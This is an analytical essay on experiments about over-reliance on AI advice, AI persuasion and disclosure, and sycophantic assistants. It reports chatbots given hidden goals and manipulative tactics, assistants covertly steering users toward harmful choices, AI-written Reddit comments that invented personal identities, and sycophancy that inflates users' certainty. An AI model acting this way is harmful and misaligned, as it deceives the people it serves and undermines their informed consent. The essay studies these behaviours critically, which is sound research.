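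People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% sure of their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Some of that increase was justified, because the chatbot group got about 51% of answers correct across right and wrong advice, over 5 points more than people working alone. But confidence rose by nearly 12 points, and it did not fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence separately for each puzzle, people were about equally sure whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. They had little sense of which answers to recheck, and they would have needed that to accept a particular piece of advice knowingly.

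Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands one part of a task to a tool such as a calculator and keeps thinking about the rest. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they repeated its mistake in 73.2% of their answers. They rejected the mistake and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%.

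Calling this behaviour "surrender" goes further than these percentages justify. The classification counts participants as surrendering even if they thought hard about the bat and the ball, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents themselves and then found that the chatbot agreed. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed the decision over. If so, they cannot have authorised the handover. But the experiments measured how sure people were of their answers, not whether they knew they had deferred.

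### How much resistance went unused

The first experiment gives a way to estimate how many right answers the faulty chatbot cost. Let *a* be the share of puzzles that people get right alone, and *f* the share they get right when a faulty chatbot is available. Let *L* be the share they would have got right alone but now get wrong, and *G* the share they would have got wrong alone but now get right, perhaps because a bad explanation set them thinking. Then

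$$f = a - L + G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = (a - f) + G \geq a - f.$$

With *a* at 45.8% and *f* at 31.5%, *L* is at least 14.3 points, because *G* cannot be negative. Dividing by 45.8 gives 31%, so the faulty chatbot made people miss at least 31% of the questions they would have got right alone. The data give no useful maximum, since in principle people could have missed all of those questions and got others right instead.

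The estimate depends on random assignment having made the two groups equally good at puzzles. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 23% to 40%. The real range is wider, because the published standard errors are about what one would get by treating each person's seven answers as independent.

The figure also understates the effect of the advice, because it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If a closed chatbot has no effect, the overall loss of 14.3 points comes entirely from the puzzles where they opened it, and the loss on those puzzles is 27.1 points. If people would also have got 45.8% of those puzzles right alone, they lost about 59% of the right answers they would have given. The second assumption is weaker, since people may have asked for help mainly with puzzles they found hard.

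People followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time. But people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so as many as two-thirds of those who followed the wrong advice might have been wrong without it.

When someone who could solve a puzzle alone gets it wrong after a chatbot's bad advice, the error is evidence that they could have resisted the advice but didn't. This holds only if people who can solve a puzzle can also reject a wrong solution to it, which may be false. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a fluent explanation of why the ball costs 10 cents could prevent the reasoning that would otherwise have led the person to the correct answer of 5 cents. In that case the chatbot reduced the person's ability to resist, and the error should be attributed to the system. Comparing people with and without the chatbot cannot distinguish these possibilities, but giving people a reason to try harder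 might.

### Two readings of the incentive result

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and immediate feedback raised the override rate from 20% to 42%. Participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery.

One reading is that people could have resisted the chatbot's wrong answers more often than they did. With the same kinds of puzzle and the same chatbot, modest encouragement doubled the rate at which they resisted. They also followed its correct answers more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it told them. If people can tell good advice from bad when it matters to them, some of those who fail to do so are not using an ability they have.

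The accuracy figures complicate this. Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, so the calculation of lost answers can be repeated.

| Group | Right alone | Right with a faulty chatbot available | Minimum share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

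Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, with or without help, but the faulty chatbot still reduced their number of right answers by about the same proportion. This suggests that much of the rise in overrides came from people getting better at the puzzles rather than relying less on the chatbot. The estimates are noisy because the unaided figures use only one puzzle per person.

The first reading has more support on puzzles where people opened the chatbot. With pay and feedback, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 37.1% of the time, up from about 18%. If their unaided scores show how they would have done on those puzzles alone, the share of right answers lost fell from about 57% to 42%. Both results could be true if the paid participants resisted each wrong answer better but opened the chatbot more often, and so saw more wrong answers.

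The other reading is that checking has a cost, and that people reasonably avoid paying it. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would lead to the right answer if it is, *v* the value of being right and *c* the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile when

$$q \times s \times v > c.$$

For example, if the prize is 20 cents, a participant who thinks the chatbot gets one such puzzle in 50 wrong, and who expects to correct half of its errors, would expect to gain an average of a fifth of a cent by checking. If the participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, the expected gain would be five cents. Pay raises *v* and feedback raises the participant's estimate of *q*. The experiment introduced both at once, so its results can't separate their effects, but the example suggests that feedback may have mattered more.

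Other findings fit this account. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely on AI less when an error would be harmful, as in an email to a boss, than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that health professionals defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

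Shaw and Nave's second experiment fits less well with the idea that people defer more when checking is harder. A 30-second limit on each puzzle should then have increased deference, but people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. Their success after rejecting a wrong answer did fall under the limit, because more of them then made a mistake of their own or ran out of time.

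Both readings can be true, since a person may be able to resist and have good reason not to bother, but they have different implications for consent. People who weighed the effort of checking against the risk and decided to rely on the chatbot came close to authorising that reliance, while people who never thought of checking authorised nothing, however sensible their behaviour looks. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies limited time and attention as causes of over-reliance, which supports the reading that people had good reason not to check, but it also describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. Shaw likewise told Dolan that users often slip into surrender without realising it. On that view, "reasonably avoid" is misleading, because most people never weighed the effort against the risk.

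#### Could participants have known?

Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had rigged the chatbot so that half of its answers to the puzzles were wrong. That error rate is far higher than anyone would expect from experience with a good model on questions of this kind. Wharton Executive Education acknowledges that deferring to an AI can be entirely rational in structured tasks where it is more accurate than people. A participant who trusted the chatbot for that reason was following a sound rule in an experiment set up to make it fail, so it seems unfair to call this a failure to resist.

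The objection is a good reason not to blame people for following the wrong answers, but it does not invalidate the measurement, because the puzzles contained the evidence needed to reject those answers and the chatbot did not hide it. People made some use of that evidence. In the first experiment, they overrode wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, without anyone warning them.

The group with feedback offers a better test because its members could discover during the task that the chatbot made mistakes. They still followed well over half of its wrong answers. But a person needs to see an error or two before revising a favourable opinion, and each member saw only about three, which left little opportunity to apply the lesson.

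A fairer experiment would tell some participants the chatbot's true error rate before they began and vary pay separately. People who knew that half of the answers were wrong, had time to check and still copied them would have largely accepted that risk. If others changed their behaviour on learning the rate, this would show that their earlier reliance rested on a mistaken belief about the chatbot's accuracy.

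### Trials with clinicians

Puzzles have low stakes, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay participants. Doctors have training, a professional duty to check advice, and patients who may suffer if they don't. If people over-relied on AI only because they didn't care about the outcome, doctors should rarely do it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors who were all trained to use AI and free to ignore its advice. Some received recommendations with deliberate errors, while the others received error-free ones. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those exposed to errors scored 14 points lower. The gap in the accuracy of their leading diagnosis was 18.3 points.

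Both groups in the medical trial had AI advice, so the 14-point gap combines the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no unaided group to separate the two. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between right and wrong advice was 39.5 points, but only 14.3 of those points were a loss compared with working alone. The medical trial shows that trained doctors do not reliably filter out errors, but it doesn't estimate how many correct diagnoses they would have made without help.

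*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped radiologists mainly when the advice was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively.

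The three groups of radiologists performed equally well while the software was right, and differences in their ability to resist its suggestions appeared only when it was wrong. A hospital that monitored them only while the software was working well would have missed those differences. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images on which the software was wrong, although its ten correct suggestions at the start had given them some reason to trust it.

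In medicine, a doctor may knowingly accept the risk of relying on an AI system but cannot consent to it on the patient's behalf. The patient bears much of the harm and may not know that the system had any part in the diagnosis.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Several researchers recommend that people commit to an answer before they consult an AI system. Shaw gave this advice to Dolan's readers for when they want to protect their skills or critical thinking. An essay in TIME recommends that radiologists study an MRI scan carefully before they use an AI tool as a second opinion. People who already have an answer can compare it with the advice, and a disagreement shows them that at least one answer is wrong. If they see the advice first, they may never think of a different answer.

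Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that make people stop and think before they agree. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that have helped people rely on AI more appropriately. They found no such benefit from showing people how uncertain the AI was, or from explaining its predictions with examples or with the features behind them.

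The best recent evidence from clinicians is less favourable to having people form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then produced a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it after. Accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better than the clinician-first group.

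This does not refute the case for answering first, because nobody had planted errors in the AI's advice. When the advice is good, a design that makes people more independent can also make them benefit less from it. This is a real risk in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

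Whether answering first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 3 points when the advice is good, roughly the gap between the two groups in the trial, and raises accuracy by 20 points when the advice is bad. The 20-point figure is invented for illustration, since the trial did not measure that effect. Answering first would then raise average accuracy if more than about 13% of the advice was bad. A clinic with a very accurate system might reasonably show the advice first, at least if it cared only about average accuracy and not about keeping its doctors' skills.

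The three-step design requires participants to form their own view first, which is also a recommended way to reduce over-reliance. Most of the experiments in the review may therefore have reduced the behaviour they were meant to measure. Changing an answer also takes more effort than keeping it, as von Felten and colleagues point out, so the design may exaggerate people's independence, including their tendency to reject good advice. People who open a chatbot because they don't want to think about a question have no initial answer to keep, so the results may not apply to them.

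The first answer also does not stay independent for long when people use the same system repeatedly. In the diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants working with the dengue-heavy model began to diagnose dengue more often as the task went on, even before they saw its advice on a new patient. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a person can reject most of a system's advice case by case and still absorb its bias. The two reliance rates would not measure this influence, because in both, the first answer stands for what the person thinks without the system.

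## Experiments that try to persuade people

Many of the questions on which an AI system might persuade someone have no agreed right answer, such as whether the police should use facial recognition or how much risk to take with savings. Researchers can't count errors on such questions, so they measure how much people's opinions change. Gausen regards randomised trials with real people as the gold standard for this, because the effect of an argument depends on who hears it, how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place. But a change of opinion is harder to interpret than a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, because the person may have learned something.

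### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, one for each pairing of a subject (public policy, finance or health) with a country (the UK, the US or India). The chatbot was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal such as live facial recognition by the police. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

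The researchers then randomly divided people into groups. Some talked for at least five turns to a chatbot that had a secret goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics to reach it. The researchers gave others a chatbot with a secret goal but without those instructions, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest turned over information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures only the effect a conversation has beyond that of reading biased information.

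Afterwards people gave their view again. The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the chatbot or cards favoured. Then came decisions about money. Participants could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment plan, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of their supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end. The published counts give these shares:

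| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped view, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped view, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped view, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked the extra bonus, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a trial, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The shares for flipped views cover only people who started on the opposite side. Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the chatbot with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, although the share who flipped did not quite double.

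In finance and policy, both chatbots flipped more views than the cards. In health, only the chatbot told to manipulate did. The researchers suspect the health cards worked unusually well because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive.

The chatbot affected people's willingness to commit money less than it affected their opinions, and the difference from the cards was larger than chance might produce only in finance. The finance measure is also loose, because it counts anyone who staked the bonus on their own final plan, including people who ended up preferring the fund the chatbot had argued against. It therefore measures how firmly people backed a decision more than whether the chatbot had changed it. Committing money is not simply a stricter test of belief, since on policy and health, Indian participants were the most willing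 to commit money even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues separate how often a model tries to manipulate, which they call propensity, from how often people move, which they call efficacy. The table above shows efficacy. For propensity, they used a language model to search the chatbot's replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or belittling an outside group, sowing doubt about other sources of information, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. Then

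$$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{replies with at least one cue}}{\text{all replies}}$$

Propensity, the share of replies containing a manipulative cue, was 30.3% when the researchers told the chatbot to manipulate and 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Each conversation had at least five replies, and at the 8.8% rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue if cues occurred independently. Cues probably cluster, which would make the true share smaller.

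The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but on policy questions it raised the share of flipped views only from 46% to 49%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with groups of this size, the results are also compatible with a true effect anywhere from a slight decrease to an increase of nine or ten points.

The individual cues did not consistently predict success either. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations that contained belittling remarks about an outside group or attempts to cast doubt on other sources. None of the cues was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

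There are several possible explanations. Both chatbots had a secret goal and a supply of one-sided arguments, which may have produced most of the effect. The model may also have turned to guilt and fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case the cues would result from failed persuasion rather than cause it. The cue counts are also noisy, because the judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. Errors of that size would make any real relationship harder to detect.

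The evidence is also narrower than the general claim that manipulative tactics add little. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model only on that subject. In the health conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate flipped 55% of views, compared with 41% for the one given only a goal.

Still, the policy results suggest that a user's willingness is hard to infer from a transcript. An appeal to guilt doesn't show that the user moved against their will, since most of the people who flipped after talking to the manipulative chatbot would probably have flipped without the extra cues, and many would have done so after reading six cards. Nor does the absence of such cues show that the user was freely persuaded. The chatbot without manipulative instructions also hid its goal, and people who misunderstand the purpose of an influence are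 poorly placed to consent to it.

Many participants mistook the aim of the chatbot told to manipulate them. The researchers asked whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. On a five-point scale, average agreement in the finance experiments was 3.8 for both chatbots. In the policy experiments, it was 3.5 for the chatbot told to manipulate and 3.6 for the other.

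### Hidden incentives in advice

The DeepMind chatbots argued for positions that a sensible person might hold, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden goals that were plainly bad for the user. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying more than the person needed or responding to a conflict with self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again.

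One assistant tried to benefit the user. With its help, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial decisions and 12.8% of emotional ones. When the assistant secretly promoted a harmful option, the figures rose to 61.4% and 42.3%. Another assistant had the same kind of hidden goal plus a repertoire of psychological tactics, and it did no better, at 59.6% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the simple hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral assistant in the financial decisions, which would shrink the gap from 33 points to about 27.)

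Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice. The neutral assistant moved people to the best option in 31.7% of financial decisions, while the one with a simple hidden goal did so in 5.3%. The experiment had no group that decided alone, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the assistant's pushing and how much from the absence of help.

Most people called the assistants with hidden goals helpful. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of those who used the assistant with the simple goal volunteered that it seemed to have a motive of its own, compared with 28.9% of those who used the one with tactics. The tactics may have made the influence easier to notice without making it stronger, but groups of about forty people are too small to establish this. The researchers never asked about motives directly, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

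Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied the question in everyday advice, using a framework they call PUPPET. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a problem, such as loneliness, overwork or whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Across six conditions, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, a benevolent one or none, and either had the person's profile or did not. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful incentive was to encourage dependence on the chatbot and the benevolent one to encourage independence from it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as whether AI can provide emotional support.

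Beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. Most people's beliefs hardly changed, while some changed a lot in one direction or the other. The average covers all six conditions, including those with no hidden incentive, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation.

Shen and colleagues also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to every conversation. A general rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the belief change, and the other scores were almost unrelated to it. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4. The test is a little unfair to the detectors because it ignores direction. Someone who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. Even so, the result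 is consistent with DeepMind's.

The benevolent incentives help distinguish harm from lack of consent. Secretly steering an overworked person towards rest may well do them good, and they might approve if they found out, but they have not agreed to it. A study that counted only harmful outcomes would miss such cases.

### Telling people beforehand

Disclosure experiments apply the publicity test by checking whether an influence still works when people know about it. They are the closest researchers have to a test of informed acceptance, and the results depend heavily on what people learn.

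Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this rise, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

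*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an "AI-generated" label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position and was instructed to hide its persuasive goal. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone. The group that saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. The group that saw a prominent label before and during the chat moved 13.1 points. The group that saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its goal, moved 6.3 points.

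The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% of people knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The instructions did give people new information, and afterwards they found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more, though they were no angrier.

Orchinik and Rand's short notice about persuasive chatbots also removed about half of the effect. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues looks like an exception, because an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably reduce the effect there. This may be because the labels revealed little and the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. Or shoppers may object less to being steered than voters do, because they came for a recommendation and a sponsored book can still be a good read.

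In another version of the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their promotional intent. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, because the models promoted the books less forcefully, and the share who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. A company that cares about complaints as well as sales might prefer this version, which leaves its customers less able to consent.

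#### What survives disclosure

Some of the 6.3-point shift that remained after full disclosure may be influence that people knowingly accepted. A person can read that a chatbot will argue for a policy, listen, and find the argument good. Others may have tried to resist and failed, like Marianne, Klenk's angry Twitter user. The average doesn't show how many people were in each position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the shift could be drift that would appear whenever people answer the same questions twice. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may also report less change than they feel, to avoid looking gullible.

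The main omission is that participants had no chance to refuse, since they had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. After that, those who had seen its instructions wrote slightly more messages than those given no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), perhaps because they were interested or because they were arguing back. The closest measure of objection is how they judged the campaign behind the chatbot. They rated its methods as less acceptable than people who had seen only the label did, and supported stronger penalties for it. Even so, on average they moved towards the campaign's position. A closer test of acceptance would show people the instructions and then let them choose between that chatbot, a neutral one and none.

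A single disclosure at the start also can't cover everything that happens later. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) raises this problem for chatbots that monitor a person's bodily signals and adjust their arguments in response. A notice can tell people that they are being monitored without saying which replies the monitoring shaped. The same paper cites earlier research in which disclosure changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they chose or shared, so disapproval of the content doesn't reliably show that people resisted its influence.

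### The Reddit experiment

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. They have consented to persuasion as clearly as anyone has. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-generated comments there without saying that an AI had written them.

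*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how a secret chatbot experiment on Reddit worked. For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies, used a language model to rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. In one version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the researchers' draft, which is no longer public, found the system's comments three to six times more persuasive than those of humans.

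The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that the subreddit was an ethical setting because people there "ask for arguments against views they hold". The researchers also said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

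This defence is right that the forum's members invited persuasion, but it overstates what they agreed to. People consent to an act as it is described, and here it was described as argument from other people under the forum's rules. Those rules forbade undisclosed AI, as the researchers admitted. In their announcement, preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators call the forum "a decidedly human space" and say they would have refused permission. Even their permission would have settled only whether the experiment broke the rules, since moderators can't consent to persuasion on behalf of each member.

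Some comments also claimed a personal identity. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the 1,532 comments in the public archive claimed an identity in the first person, and that 64.7% appealed to personal experience. They also report that 46.1% targeted someone's identity, but that category is broad. One of their examples is included because it mentions teenagers, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the system exploited its guesses about a particular poster.

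A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report objected that the source of words shouldn't matter, especially where everybody uses a pseudonym. In the label experiments, people's views shift about as much whether or not a label tells them that an AI wrote the text, but this doesn't show what they agreed to. Similarly, a patient can object to a hospital switching surgeons without asking, even if they would have recovered equally well with either. Inventing a rape also gives readers false evidence, while a pseudonym only hides the writer's name. Members know that some strangers online lie, but accepting that risk doesn't mean they consent to being lied to.

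The deltas have the same weakness, because members gave them to arguments from people who did not exist. A delta otherwise seems better evidence of acceptance than most laboratory measures, since the person declares publicly that a comment changed their mind. The researchers could have learned a good deal about consent by asking those members, once they knew the truth, whether they still held the new view.

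The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but later said that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Disclosing that an account is a bot solves only part of the consent problem. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users from several accounts, including one whose profile described it as a bot with a directive to give awards. They did not ask the recipients for consent, and they planned to explain the study afterwards in a public post. Recipients of the bot's awards could see from its profile that it was a bot, but not that they were part of an experiment.

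### What participants had agreed to

Paid participants, unlike the Reddit members, know they are in a study, but they can agree to take part without agreeing to the influence that the study measures. DeepMind's finance participants thought they were testing an investment platform, so they had agreed to try a product and answer questions about it. Telling them more might well have changed the result, as the disclosure experiments suggest. Researchers who want to measure hidden influence therefore have to withhold the information that people would need to consent to it.

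Persuasion experiments vary in how much they withhold from participants. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and the researchers did not hide the use of AI. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had already agreed to join studies that involve deception. This is a kind of advance consent, but to deception in general, not to a chatbot that disparages rival books. Recruiting this way also excludes people who refuse to be deceived for research, who might be the most likely to object to steering.

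These studies also restrict how participants can resist. Participants in DeepMind's policy study could not leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the campaign groups were fictitious. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere. These controls are sensible, but they prevent doubtful participants from checking claims as they ordinarily would, so the studies can't be used to estimate unused resistance. Participants may also lower their guard because they trust researchers not to harm them.

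Ethical limits narrow the samples further. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make the study distressing, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. Both decisions were right, but as a result the experiments provide the least evidence about the users whose competence to consent is most in doubt.

Researchers can use debriefing to find out what people think once they are informed, but most of these studies don't measure views afterwards. DeepMind's participants gave their final views before they watched a video, read an explanation and passed a quiz about the experiment. Sabour and colleagues revealed the best option in each scenario, and Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive, but both measured the change in people's views before the debriefing. The results therefore show how far people moved while they were uninformed, but not whether they would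 stand by the change once informed.

Salvi and colleagues did ask again by repeating their offer of a dollar in place of the book. But a debriefing also influences people, and some readers may give up a book because a researcher, who has some authority, has just implied that they were fooled. Readers who had used an ordinary search page are a useful comparison, because they also learned that the page had promoted certain books. The share of them who kept their book fell by only 1.2 points, compared with about 5 points among readers whose chatbot had actively promoted titles. This suggests that people were reacting to the sales pitch and not just to the researchers. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among readers whose chatbot had listed the sponsored books first, in neutral language and without a sales pitch.

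## Experiments on assistants that flatter their users

In the persuasion experiments, someone other than the user chose the position the chatbot argued for, whereas a sycophantic assistant takes its position from the user. Users may therefore grow more certain of their opinions while barely changing them, and they have little reason to suspect influence because the assistant has not contradicted them.

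When a user describes a quarrel with their partner and asks "is this manipulation?", their suspicion has already shaped the description. If the assistant agrees, the user treats this as a second opinion from someone with no stake in the matter and becomes surer. They then take the answer for granted and ask "why does he manipulate me?" A few questions later they may ask "how do I leave a manipulator?", and by then the conversation is unlikely to return to whether the partner was manipulative at all.

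Assistants can also become more agreeable when users sound more certain. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that models were least sycophantic in response to plain statements, more sycophantic when a sentence began with "I believe", and most sycophantic when it began with "I am convinced". The models were also more sycophantic about hobbies and social relationships than about medical or mental health topics.

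### A worked example

Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner is manipulative. An independent adviser, working from imperfect evidence, would agree with the suspicion 60% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Now suppose the assistant agrees automatically in a share *s* of its replies and behaves like the independent adviser in the rest. Each agreement should then multiply the odds by only

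$$\frac{s + 0.6(1-s)}{s + 0.4(1-s)}.$$

If *s* is 0.6, this is 0.84/0.76, or about 1.105. That value is realistic, since Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

| Agreements in a row | Belief if the user assumes independence | Belief justified if *s* = 0.6 | Belief justified if the assistant always agrees |
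|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% | 50% |

After five agreements, the user who overestimates the assistant's independence is 26 points too confident, although their arithmetic is correct.

Disagreement from such an assistant keeps its full weight as evidence, because the assistant disagrees only when it is answering independently. One disagreement should therefore cancel about four agreements, but the mistaken user lets it cancel only one. Even the 73% is too high, because the calculation treats each reply as based on new evidence, when ten replies about the same quarrel are closer to one opinion repeated ten times.

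### Models of a rational user

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about their flawless reasoner, who mistakes examples chosen to fit a hypothesis for evidence from the world. After some initial evidence *d*₀, the user gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀) and voices one, *h*\*, picked in proportion to those probabilities. The assistant replies with a fitting example *d*₁. Averaged over the hypotheses a user might voice and the examples they might receive, the new belief in *h* is

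$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The last sum on the left equals the denominator, so they cancel, leaving *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀). Summing this over every possible example gives the belief the user started with.

Suppose a hundred users each think a false hypothesis is 30% likely. About thirty of them voice it and tend to receive examples that strengthen it, while the other seventy voice the true one and tend to receive examples that weaken the false one. The average belief in the false hypothesis stays at 30%, so the group has learned nothing, even though individual users grow more certain.

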